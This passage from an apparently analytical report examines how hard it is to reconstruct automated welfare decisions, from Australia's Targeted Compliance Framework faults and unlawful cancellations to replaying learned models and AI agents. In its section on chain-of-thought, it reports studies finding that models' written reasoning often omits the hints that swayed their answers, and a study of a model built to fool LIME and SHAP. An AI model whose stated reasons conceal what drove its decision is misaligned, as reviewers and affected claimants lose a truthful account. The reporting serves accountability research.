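| Did the same after a policy change | After December 2020 | June 2021 | August–September 2023 | See above |
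| Kept people there after the removal of a demerit | With the 2023 fixes | February 2024 | April 2024 | 73 |
| Let people in before their assessment was complete | July 2018 | May 2024 | June 2024 | 88 |

In February 2024, DEWR found a fault that the fixes for the first two had caused. It led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people before DEWR corrected it.

Deloitte groups these faults into three defects affecting at least 1,326 people, and reports that two of them went undetected for over five years. This is clearly right for the May 2024 fault, but it conflicts with the Ombudsman's timeline for the oldest one. According to that timeline, DEWR's IT staff identified the oldest fault in April 2020, less than two years after the launch, but DEWR's programme checks uncovered the wrong penalties only in July 2023. The most likely explanation is that the IT staff knew about the fault in the software,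 but for more than three years the people running the programme did not know what it was doing to job seekers.

Deloitte objected to the word "defect". In its view, the software mostly did what its builders had told it to do, but they had made errors in turning the programme's intentions into rules. Such faults are hard to spot because the system doesn't crash and the letters still go out on time.

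Deloitte put the detected error rate below 0.01% and argued that this did not justify suspending the whole framework. But the figure counts only errors that DEWR detected, and Deloitte had just described how poorly equipped DEWR was to detect them. Comparing the 1,326 cases with the whole caseload of about 640,000 people a month also understates the problem, because these faults affected the Penalty Zone, which most people on the caseload never reach. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, only 6,895 people received financial penalties in 2023–24, and 1,326 is not negligible compared with that number.

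### Three sets of files for one decision

Much of the information needed for an explanation came from people rather than software, and those people worked for different organisations. Providers decided whether a job seeker had a valid reason. Services Australia decided whether she was capable of meeting her requirements and, once she was in the Penalty Zone, whether she had a reasonable excuse. DEWR supervised both and remained responsible for the whole framework.

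Services Australia's officers often had little information about the job seekers they interviewed. In the interviews that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff observed, the background recorded by providers looked minimal and generic, so the result depended heavily on how well job seekers could explain their circumstances to a stranger. Between July and September 2024, officers found that 51% of the people they assessed could not meet the requirements in their job plans. In about six out of ten of these cases, the main reason was information the person had only just disclosed. Some of this information may have been new to the provider too, but the Ombudsman points out that some job seekers may have already told their provider, without knowing that the provider had never recorded it.

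Reviewers often rejected the providers' decisions. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures by people in the Penalty Zone and overturned 27% of them, about 4,900, after speaking to the person, usually because of a medical condition or confusion about the requirement. DEWR removed almost one in five of the failures it examined in its own desk reviews. These checks worked, but only at certain points. Job seekers could not formally appeal against a demerit or the assessment that put them in the Penalty Zone.

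A job seeker who wanted to know why she had lost her payment would have had to rely mostly on a phone call, in which an officer was supposed to explain the outcome. The officer was also supposed to record the reasons and evidence. The standard cancellation letter then told her only that she had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement, and invited her in small print to call if she disagreed. Services Australia may therefore have had an explanation but did not put it in the letter.

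Deloitte reported that it received no record of human decision-making. By law, only DEWR's Secretary, its most senior official, or the Secretary's delegate may make certain discretionary decisions. Deloitte found no evidence that anyone had made these decisions properly. It also found no central store of them, and no one it interviewed knew of one.

Some records did exist, however. The Ombudsman's staff watched recordings of four Services Australia investigations, and officers there had instructions to write down their reasons. Deloitte's shorter statement of assurance, issued in June 2025 under the same title, lists interviews with DEWR staff among its procedures but none with Services Australia staff. So another agency probably held at least part of the missing record. DEWR still failed, because it was responsible for the framework and did not know where the evidence for its own decisions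 was. But no agency's files could have explained one group of decisions, because no person had made them.

### One word in April 2022

Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act left little room for judgement at the final step. The Secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment of a person in the Penalty Zone who had persistently failed to meet her obligations and had no reasonable excuse. The software was built to match this rule, so once a Services Australia officer had considered and rejected the person's excuse and recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment automatically.

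On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may", so the officer also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response for the person. The explanatory memorandum, which sets out a bill's purpose for Parliament, gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day.

Neither agency changed its software or its procedures. Officers still considered only the excuse, and the system still cancelled payments as soon as they recorded a failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 985 cancellations affected 964 people. (Some outlets have printed 9,642 because a footnote number, 2, ran into the 964.) According to the Ombudsman's second report, 46% of those affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of the job seekers using these services. About 24% had a recorded vulnerability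 such as mental illness or homelessness.

The fault was that neither a person nor a computer program exercised the discretion. Automation was not unlawful in itself. The act allows the Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and according to the Ombudsman's guidance, Australian courts have not settled whether a human must always exercise a discretion.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's first report describes how two agencies missed a change in the law that one of them had drafted. DEWR's policy staff wanted the law to fit existing practice better, and told the lawyers that no process would change. The policy staff assumed the lawyers knew that the system cancelled payments automatically, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later explained that, in the lawyers' view, the amendment was "never designed to support automation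 of decisions".

Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021, when it saw a draft of the bill, asked what removing "must" would do, and said a meeting was "critically important". The agencies met on 27 April. DEWR wrote afterwards that the bill would support existing processes and that it understood the bill would not affect Services Australia, though the agencies could reassess if they found an effect. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again, and the agency could not produce a record of how it had satisfied itself. The government introduced the bill a month after the meeting.

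A documented link between the cancellation rule and section 42AF(2) would have pointed anyone who amended the section to the rule. This would probably have helped, but perhaps less than it seems. DEWR's policy staff already knew that the system cancelled automatically, but nobody had told them that the word "may" made this unlawful. For the link to change that, a lawyer would have had to follow it and read the rule.

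Unlike the rest of the framework, these cancellations are also easy to explain. An officer rejected a job seeker's excuse, and the software cancelled the payment. DEWR could have given that explanation for any of the 985 cancellations and still had no justification for cancelling the payment.

### Seventeen months to notice, ten to stop

Both agencies had quality checks, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined why they had failed. In its reviews, DEWR mostly checked whether particular decisions were sound, and did not test whether the system complied with the act. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that lacked a basis in legislation, but they too assumed that automatic cancellation had one, so they were unlikely to find that it did not.

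Parliament had tried to add a safeguard. The act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023. After the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier unlawful debt-recovery scheme, it postponed the framework so that it would fit government-wide rules still being prepared. The Ombudsman thought this was a poor reason to go over three years without a framework, since the Secretary could have issued one and revised it later.

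In September 2023, about 17 months after the amendment, external lawyers who happened to be advising DEWR on something else pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice on the point. It received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. The final advice arrived in September, two months after the pause, so DEWR evidently did not need it to act.

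The Ombudsman thought it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. He concluded that by March 2024 it knew enough to stop, and that by continuing it had passed the risk to job seekers.

The system made 985 cancellations over about 117 weeks, or 8.4 a week. If they came at an even rate, about 350 followed the lawyers' first warning and about 130 followed the arrival of the draft advice. The real numbers may differ, but even a pause in March would have come too late for most of the people affected, because most of the delay came before the problem was noticed.

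Telling the people affected took even longer. DEWR made no announcement in July 2024. It briefed the Ombudsman on 27 November and published a short note with its quarterly figures the next day. In February 2025 the Secretary made a statement to a Senate committee, and the first letters to affected job seekers went out on 5 June. By then, someone whose payment was cancelled in April 2022 had waited more than three years to hear that the cancellation was unlawful.

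The software did not always stop cancelling payments after a decision to pause. On 24 September 2024 the Secretary paused another cancellation power, section 42AM, which applies to people who fail to reconnect within four weeks. According to Deloitte, the system still cancelled the payments of 45 people between October and December. These cancellations fell under a different power and a different pause from the 964, though accounts of the affair sometimes add the two figures together as if the 45 had slipped through the July pause. Deloitte considered the 45 cancellations a serious failure of control. To switch off a rule, staff have to know everywhere it operates, which is difficult without a diagram.

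### What the files could prove afterwards

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion properly. It therefore had to go back through its records of all 985 cancellations and judge what a reasonable officer would have decided, though no officer had considered the question at the time.

DEWR's systems held enough information to recommend compensation for 603 of the 964 people. DEWR invited the other 361 to send more, and 37 of the 54 who did so succeeded. After checking its own data again, DEWR recommended compensation for another 11. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80. The average was about A$1,445, roughly the four weeks' payment they had lost.

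DEWR could reconstruct what had happened to the 361 people, but it could not tell from its files whether the cancellation had caused them any loss by its own test, because nobody in 2022 had collected the facts that the discretion called for. Some of the 361 might well have lost their payments under a lawful decision too. Still, for more than a third of the people affected, the first search of the records could not establish that they were owed anything.

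The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered the whole approach unfair. DEWR had made the error and then waited so long that memories had faded, yet it asked job seekers to supply the missing history. In its first letter, DEWR did not tell them when their cancellation had happened or what had led to it. The Ombudsman would have preferred DEWR to ask everyone about all their losses, including stress, before settling on an amount. DEWR said it took this approach because the government's compensation scheme requires it to establish the actual loss in each case.

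DEWR also could not tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged between July 2022 and July 2024, or how complaints about providers had ended. Its complaints system did not hold this information in a form that staff could reliably extract. This makes $t_1$, the date of the first contest, hard to establish for this framework.

### General causes and local ones

One system can't show how common its faults are elsewhere, but some of the causes aren't specific to Australia or to welfare. Any rule-based system can drift from the law when lawyers amend the statute and programmers maintain the code separately. Testing software against its own specification is normal practice, and it will miss an error in the specification. Emergency fixes accumulate in any old program whose owner is short of time or money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman evidently thought the main lesson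 applied more widely, because he advised all agencies to keep checking automated systems against the law after it changes.

The survey behind *Accountability Capture* suggests that split responsibility is also common. When an agency shares the work, part of the record will often belong to someone else unless the agency's contracts address this.

The particular form of the split seems more specific to Australia. Private companies both helped people find work and recorded the failures that could lead to them losing income. These early decisions counted toward a long series of escalating penalties with few rights of appeal, so an early error could go unchallenged until someone lost a payment. Most systems that decide a single claim have no such series of penalties.

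The 2022 amendment was also unusual because its drafters wrote in a broad discretion but intended nothing to change, which gave everyone a reason not to check the software. An openly ambitious reform would have prompted somebody to ask what the software needed. Deloitte also cites a shortage of money for maintaining the system, mostly due to limits that others had placed on DEWR's budget, but says this does not fully explain the lack of direction. Drawing a diagram in 2018 would have cost little compared with what followed.

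### The department's response

DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's first report, and Services Australia accepted those addressed to it. DEWR acknowledged that its checks were scattered across legal, policy and operational teams and did not suit such a complex system. DEWR also accepted the second report's recommendations, as far as they concerned the department, in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (December 2025).

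In March 2025 the Secretary also stopped reducing payments for persistent failures and cancelling them for people who had lost a job through their own conduct. The welfare body ACOSS said the problems behind these pauses had affected more than 10,000 people. The problem with section 42AM cancellations may extend far beyond the original 964, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report cites an analysis in *The Guardian* that put unlawful cancellations at more than 300,000. The Ombudsman noted the concern but did not investigate it.

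In its mid-year budget update in December 2025, the government announced A$44 million to fix known faults. The Point (2026) reported that the money would largely pay for human decision-makers. In an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's Secretary, Duggan, promised to restart each power only once he was satisfied that the software and the decisions complied with the law. Decisions under section 42AF(2), which led to the 985 cancellations, would stay paused until the first quarter of 2027 so that DEWR could ensure human involvement and proper use of discretion where the law requires it.

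Cancellations under section 42AM resumed on 26 October 2026, together with suspensions for people who refuse work. DEWR had made this conditional on system tests, software changes and better guidance for decision-makers. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and several other groups objected that DEWR had not answered their questions. They pointed out that it had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause. In a later post, *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) claimed that the restored powers allow cancellation without human oversight. Duggan's promise of human involvement was about the powers that are still paused.

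DEWR reports on its website that it is testing, mapping and documenting every decision process that might affect a person's payment. Staff had to reverse-engineer cases because this work had not been done. The Digital Protections Framework that Parliament required in April 2022 is still a draft. Public consultation on it took place in September 2026, and DEWR is considering the replies.

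## Why decisions by learned models and AI agents are harder to reconstruct

Staff at DEWR could work backwards from the code of their penalty system, but a learned model has no written rules. Training sets its internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, and retraining can move a case across a decision threshold without anyone intending it. To find out how such a system treated Joan, an agency has to rely much more on replaying her case, which requires material that is easy to lose.

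### What a replay needs

Suppose Joan's office uses a trained risk model that scores each claimant from 0 to 1 on how likely her file is to contain an error. The software flags every case at 0.60 or above for an investigator. To reproduce a score and any resulting flag, the office needs the exact version of the model, the input data as it was that day, the threshold, and the preprocessing code that turns a file into numbers.

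Routine maintenance can destroy all of these. The data team retrains the model every quarter and overwrites the old one. A monthly update corrects Joan's income. A programmer decides that a missing income should count as average instead of zero, and considers this data cleaning rather than a change to the model. When the investigators have too much work, a manager raises the threshold and mentions it in an email.

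In March, version A of the model gives Joan a score of 0.61, and the software flags her. In May, the office switches to version B. Joan complains in June, so an official runs her March data through version B and gets 0.58, which is below the cutoff for a flag. He concludes that the model would never have flagged her, that a clerk must have done it by hand, and that she deserves an apology for human error. He is honest and careful, but his account is false because he tested a different version from the one that flagged her.

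A replay on the wrong version can also appear to succeed. If the office had lowered the threshold to 0.55 in May, version B's score of 0.58 would have flagged Joan, and the official would have taken this as confirmation. Matching the outcome is therefore a weak test. The decision record should include the score and the version number, so that a reviewer can see that the replay's score of 0.58 differs from the original 0.61.

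A language model, which produces text in reply to text, has more parts that the office could fail to keep. Suppose the office uses one to read each file and draft a recommendation.

| Needed for a replay | How the office loses it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, including standing instructions | Somebody rewrites the template and saves over the old one |
| The documents the system retrieved | The office updates its manual, and the same search finds other pages |
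| The model version and settings | The software requests the model by a general name, which the supplier later gives to a newer version |
| Tool calls and their results | The log holds the query to the tax database but not the reply |
| The original draft and any human edits | The clerk types over the draft, and only the final letter reaches the file |

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, suggest that public buyers include contract requirements to log inputs and outputs, trace model versions, and follow an approval process for updates. Their proposal is conceptual, and they leave testing it to later work.

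Some prompts never enter an agency's systems. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, particularly those for children with special educational needs. Participants said that council staff use ChatGPT "secretly" and paste in internal case notes. Their concern was privacy, and the interviews don't establish that any decision depended on ChatGPT's answers. But if a caseworker did rely on one, the prompt might exist only in her private account, and the council wouldn't know to look for it.

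### Models that the supplier retires

An agency that rents a model from a supplier usually can't keep every version of it, as it could with a model it trained itself, and suppliers regularly shut old models down. Microsoft normally retires a model in Azure Government, its cloud service for American public bodies, 18 months after the model's commercial launch, and every request after that returns the error "410 Gone". Microsoft notes that some model providers in its commercial cloud allow only 12 months.

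These dates can slip. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o lasted about 22 months, until 31 March 2026. Microsoft then automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-4.1 wherever a matching deployment existed. An office with such a deployment changed models without doing anything, although Microsoft promises to warn subscription owners at least 60 days ahead.

Even 22 months is short by the standards of public administration. DEWR was still working out compensation for individual cancellations more than three years after the first one. If a hosted language model had made those decisions, it would probably no longer have been available by the time the review ended.

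Users of hosted models often replace them only after they have been shut down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimates that 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Longer notice seemed to help, since the share of late changes was 89% for Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days but 13% for one OpenAI service with a year's notice. These were open-source projects, and a government department with a support contract may well do better. Late changes also don't always mean that software broke, since human reviewers classed only 40% of them as repairs.

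In 14 of 180 genuine migrations in the same study, the software suppressed the error and kept running, a rarer failure that should worry an agency more. One program for identifying breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. An agency with a similar fault could spend weeks issuing decisions attributed to a model that had processed none of the cases.

Scientists face the same problem when models are retired. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports that 41.6% of 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers referred to a model with a retirement date within two years of publication. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that lost access to some of its models because they were retired. Its main analyses can still be checked because the researchers saved 293 raw outputs. According to the paper, half of it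 would be unfalsifiable if only summary tables were available.

Saved outputs would do the same for Joan's office. If the office stored the prompt, the model version, the documents and the draft, it can still reconstruct her decision after the model is no longer available. But it can't rerun the model to test that reconstruction or to find out what the model would have recommended if her income had been lower. An agency can avoid this loss by choosing an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download and archive. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, but that is a smaller commitment than running a retired model again for a claimant.

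### Identical requests with different answers

Even while a model is available, the same request can produce different text. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally picks one partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token, which should remove the variation.

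Running a language model again on the same input does not always reproduce its original output, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

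The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. This usually changes the results only slightly, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a slight change can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. So the recommendation about Joan could depend on how busy the server was, which her office cannot see.

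A change in a model's action matters more than a change in its wording. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports on 188 queries in which a model had to call a function in another program. Changing the batch changed the call in two of them, or about 1%. The cases at risk are presumably the close ones, which are also the ones people are likely to dispute.

Engineers have largely solved this for anyone who runs the model themselves. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower, and one test took 42 seconds instead of 26. The method was soon added to SGLang, an open-source program for running models (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *CoRun* (2026) lists vLLM, a similar program, as also having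 a deterministic mode.

In January 2026, reduced output was still a reason to leave deterministic modes switched off. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests at once, where making just one of them deterministic reduced total output by 56%. Qi and colleagues have since found a way to make only the requests that need it deterministic, and report a delay of less than 1% compared with ordinary batching.

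Their guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and batch size stay the same, so it does not cover an office that replays Joan's case on next year's machines. A customer who rents a model also depends on which features the supplier enables. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI has warned users that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs, and provides a "fingerprint" that helps them notice when its system has changed.

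An office without deterministic inference can still rerun a case to see how much the model's recommendation varies. If the model recommends stopping Joan's payment in 98 of 100 runs, the variation hardly matters to her. If it does so in only 55, the result was close to a coin toss, and she would have good reason to want a person to decide her case again.

### Attribution scores and counterfactuals

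A perfect replay would return 0.61 again, but Joan still wouldn't know why. Several methods are meant to explain a score by probing the model from outside. The best known, SHAP and LIME, assign each input a share of the result.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. With $n$ inputs, the share of input $i$ is

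$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the average score when only the inputs in $S$ have Joan's values. In other words, SHAP adds Joan's inputs one at a time, notes how far the score moves when input $i$ arrives, and averages this over every possible order.

Suppose the model uses only a change of income and a change of address, and the average score is 0.30. Joan's income alone would raise the score to 0.40, her address alone to 0.35, and both together to 0.61. Income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.26 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.18. The address adds 0.05 or 0.21, so its share is 0.13. The shares add up to 0.31, the gap between Joan's score and the average score. But more than half of that gap arises only because she changed both at once, and the two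 shares don't show this. The shares also depend on which claimants the analyst uses to calculate the averages.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of Joan's file, scores them with the model, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula approximates how the model behaves on files similar to Joan's. A different random set of copies, or a different definition of "closest", can produce a different formula.

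A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Joan's might read: "If your recorded income had been 1,640 instead of 1,700, the software would not have flagged you." This helps her because she knows what to contest if the 1,700 is wrong. But staying at her old address would also have kept her from being flagged, and the office chooses which of the two explanations to give her. Neither explanation establishes that the figure was correct or that the housing act lets the office hold a change of address against her, and SHAP and LIME can't establish that either.

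Methods for explaining a learned model's decisions often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six such methods on four datasets, one of them about criminal defendants. The methods frequently differed over which inputs mattered most, and sometimes over whether an input had raised or lowered the score. Of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements. In a further study, practitioners tended to settle them by rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

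Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because each measures something slightly different. Nobody has a correct answer to compare them with, so an office under challenge could run several and send Joan the explanation that makes it look best. A dishonest supplier could go further and design a model to mislead the methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that judged real defendants by race but ignored race in the artificial cases these methods generate, so the explanations concealed its use of race. They designed the model to do this, and their experiment is not evidence that any supplier does the same.

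This kind of explanation is itself a calculation. To repeat it, an office needs a record of the method, the comparison group and the random settings. It also has to run the calculation while it can still query the model. If the model is rented, that means before the provider retires it.

### Asking the model for its reasons

People may be tempted to reconstruct a language model's decision by asking the model to explain it. Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer. To test whether that account is accurate, researchers change something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

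In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. In one test, (A) was the correct option in every worked multiple-choice example they gave the models. In another, the prompt included a remark that the user thought a particular answer was right. Both pushed the models towards wrong answers. The user's remark had the largest effect, cutting GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 36 percentage points across 13 types of task. The models' written reasoning justified the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the remark or the pattern of (A) answers.

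Unlike those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 were specially trained in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested both in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so long reasoning is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

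A hint like this resembles a stray remark in a case file. A clerk's old note that Joan was "probably working cash in hand" could make a model more likely to stop her payment, while the reasons in the draft letter referred only to her declared income.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models paired questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for models that systematically argued for the same answer to both. The revised paper reports rates from 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself openly in this test, yet it had failed to mention most of the hints it used in the hint test. The hint test seems more relevant to benefit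 decisions, because Joan's grievance would be about an influence that the letter left out.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a more favourable reading in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write anything down. When METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them, its written reasoning nearly always showed it doing so. If that holds more widely, an office could trust a model's written income calculation more than its stated reasons for finding a claimant unconvincing.

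All these figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and the figures for newer models may be higher or lower. According to Kim, Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work on it. Joan's office could run a similar test on its own model by deleting the clerk's remark and running the case again, several times if the outputs vary.

### Decisions spread over many steps

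An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending a letter, receives the result, and chooses the next action. Suppose an agent carries out Joan's annual review in 20 steps. In step 4 it searches the tax records, finds two people called J. Pritchard and picks the wrong one. In step 9 it adds up that person's wages, and in step 16 it stops Joan's payment. If the log holds only the recommendation and the reasons for it, a reviewer will see an income above the limit and no sign that it belongs to someone else.

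A fuller log holds every call the agent made, the reply it received, the time and the model version. A reviewer with that log could find the second J. Pritchard in minutes. The log would still not establish why the agent picked her, beyond whatever the agent wrote at the time. It also wouldn't show which other checks the agent could have run unless somebody recorded the list of available tools. On long tasks, the software may condense earlier steps into a summary to save space. Later steps depend on that summary, so the log has to include it too.

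Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a single answer, because small variations accumulate. If each step comes out the same with probability $p$, a run of $n$ steps does so with probability $p^n$. Taking the two changed calls in 188 from Qi and colleagues as a rough guide, $p$ is about 0.989, and for 20 steps

$$0.989^{20} \approx 0.8.$$

About one run in five would then differ from the original at some point. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that the batch changes at every step, that the steps are independent, and that an office's tasks resemble the test queries.

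A safe way to rerun the agent is to feed it the stored replies from the first run, because on live systems it would read today's tax records and might stop Joan's payment a second time. This works until the agent makes a call it didn't make the first time, for which no stored reply exists.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

On 23 April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, presented a plan to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt agentic AI.

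The statement does not mention logging the agents' decisions, explaining them or appealing against them. The same cabinet meeting approved a policy that makes digital records the official source of core data about government services. This could help preserve the inputs to a decision, but it doesn't require a record of what agents do with them. Sheikh Mohammed also said that AI would "introduce improvements in real time". If that means the systems will keep changing, replaying a past decision will require a copy of the system saved before it changed.

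It is unclear how many decisions agents will take alone. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company, says the target is achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists. He adds that problems of trust and accountability still limit full autonomy in complex areas. By August the official tone was milder. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a news agency report on a workshop for federal officials, quotes Huda Al Hashimi's slogan "Human leads, AI enables".

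The plan has moved quickly. In May the cabinet chose the first services to convert and started a programme to train 80,000 employees, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). On 25 November it approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform with a single gateway for access to AI. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists targets for speed and accuracy but none for explaining decisions. The design could still make decisions easier to explain. The government wants at least 90% of its agentic systems to run on its own secure infrastructure, where it could archive the models it controls, and it could conveniently log every request at the gateway. WAM does not report a plan to do either.

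In an opinion piece, Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, called the plan reckless. They argue that because agents decide in sequence, "the causal trail is effectively lost by the time harm becomes visible". This goes too far, since a log can preserve the sequence of steps if someone keeps one. Their examples, including the risk model behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, are older systems, not agents, so they are better evidence that governments neglect their records than that agents make records impossible.

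### Software can log more than an official writes down

Defenders of automation could reply that people's decisions are even harder to reconstruct. An official who decides Joan's case may read the file for ten minutes and write three lines. Nobody can recover what else the official noticed, or fairly retest her on the same file under another surname, because she would remember the original. Software can automatically store every input, prompt, retrieved page and reply, and an office that has kept the model can test it on 100 altered versions of the case. With full logging from the first live decision, the accountability lag would be zero, which an office of human decision-makers might never achieve.

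An office can save the inputs, the model version and the result at the moment of decision, even if the model's outputs vary or it is later retired. These records seem to be enough to reconstruct the decision, but they help less with explaining it. An official can be questioned about what she remembers, however imperfectly, while a model asked the same questions a year later has no memory of the case. It produces new text from whatever records somebody gives it, and by then it may be a different version.

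Agencies that can keep logs don't always do so. DEWR's system was also software, and staff could have stored every version of its rules from 2018. Someone has to specify the log before the first decision, pay for the storage, and make sure the supplier or a routine deletion doesn't remove it before a claimant asks for an explanation.

The faster a system makes decisions, the more of them a delay in logging affects. At 400 decisions a week, Joan's office built up an exposure of 24,000 decisions over 60 weeks. If agents handled 40,000 cases a week, an office that switched on its log one week late would exceed that total.

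## When the lag counts as closed, tested on Australia's aged-care algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set how much home care the Australian government will fund for an older person. The trained assessor who interviews the person cannot change the result. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing is responsible for the tool. The IAT's calculation is far easier to read than a language model's, but how long its accountability lag lasts depends heavily on whether the department, the older person or an outside expert needs the explanation.

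### From an interview to a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person and records answers about her health, mobility, memory and circumstances, using any of 11 clinical questionnaires that apply. One algorithm then sets her funding classification and another sets her priority in the queue, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight home-care classifications for ongoing services, each with a quarterly budget. Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 is worth A$78,106. Moving up or down one level changes the sum by A$5,300 to A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an article critical of the tool.

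The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a release of internal emails and guidance, describes a calculation with three layers. The first covers what the person can do for herself, and the second how well her needs are already met. The third adds "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than others like it. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls the algorithm rules-based, but the third layer consists of regression equations, formulas that give each factor a numerical weight. Statisticians normally estimate such weights from data, so the tool is something of a hybrid. People can still print and read its equations, unlike the internal numbers of a language model.

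Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 gives the classification decision to an official called an assessment delegate. But the department reads section 81-10 of the accompanying rules as allowing only the ongoing classification that the algorithm produces. The delegate can ask for a correction if someone entered a wrong answer, but she can't overrule the algorithm's classification when she thinks the answers are right.

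### When the output became binding

The tool existed well before its results became binding. The department began a three-month pilot in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It planned to use the resulting classifications in its older home-care programmes from July 2024.
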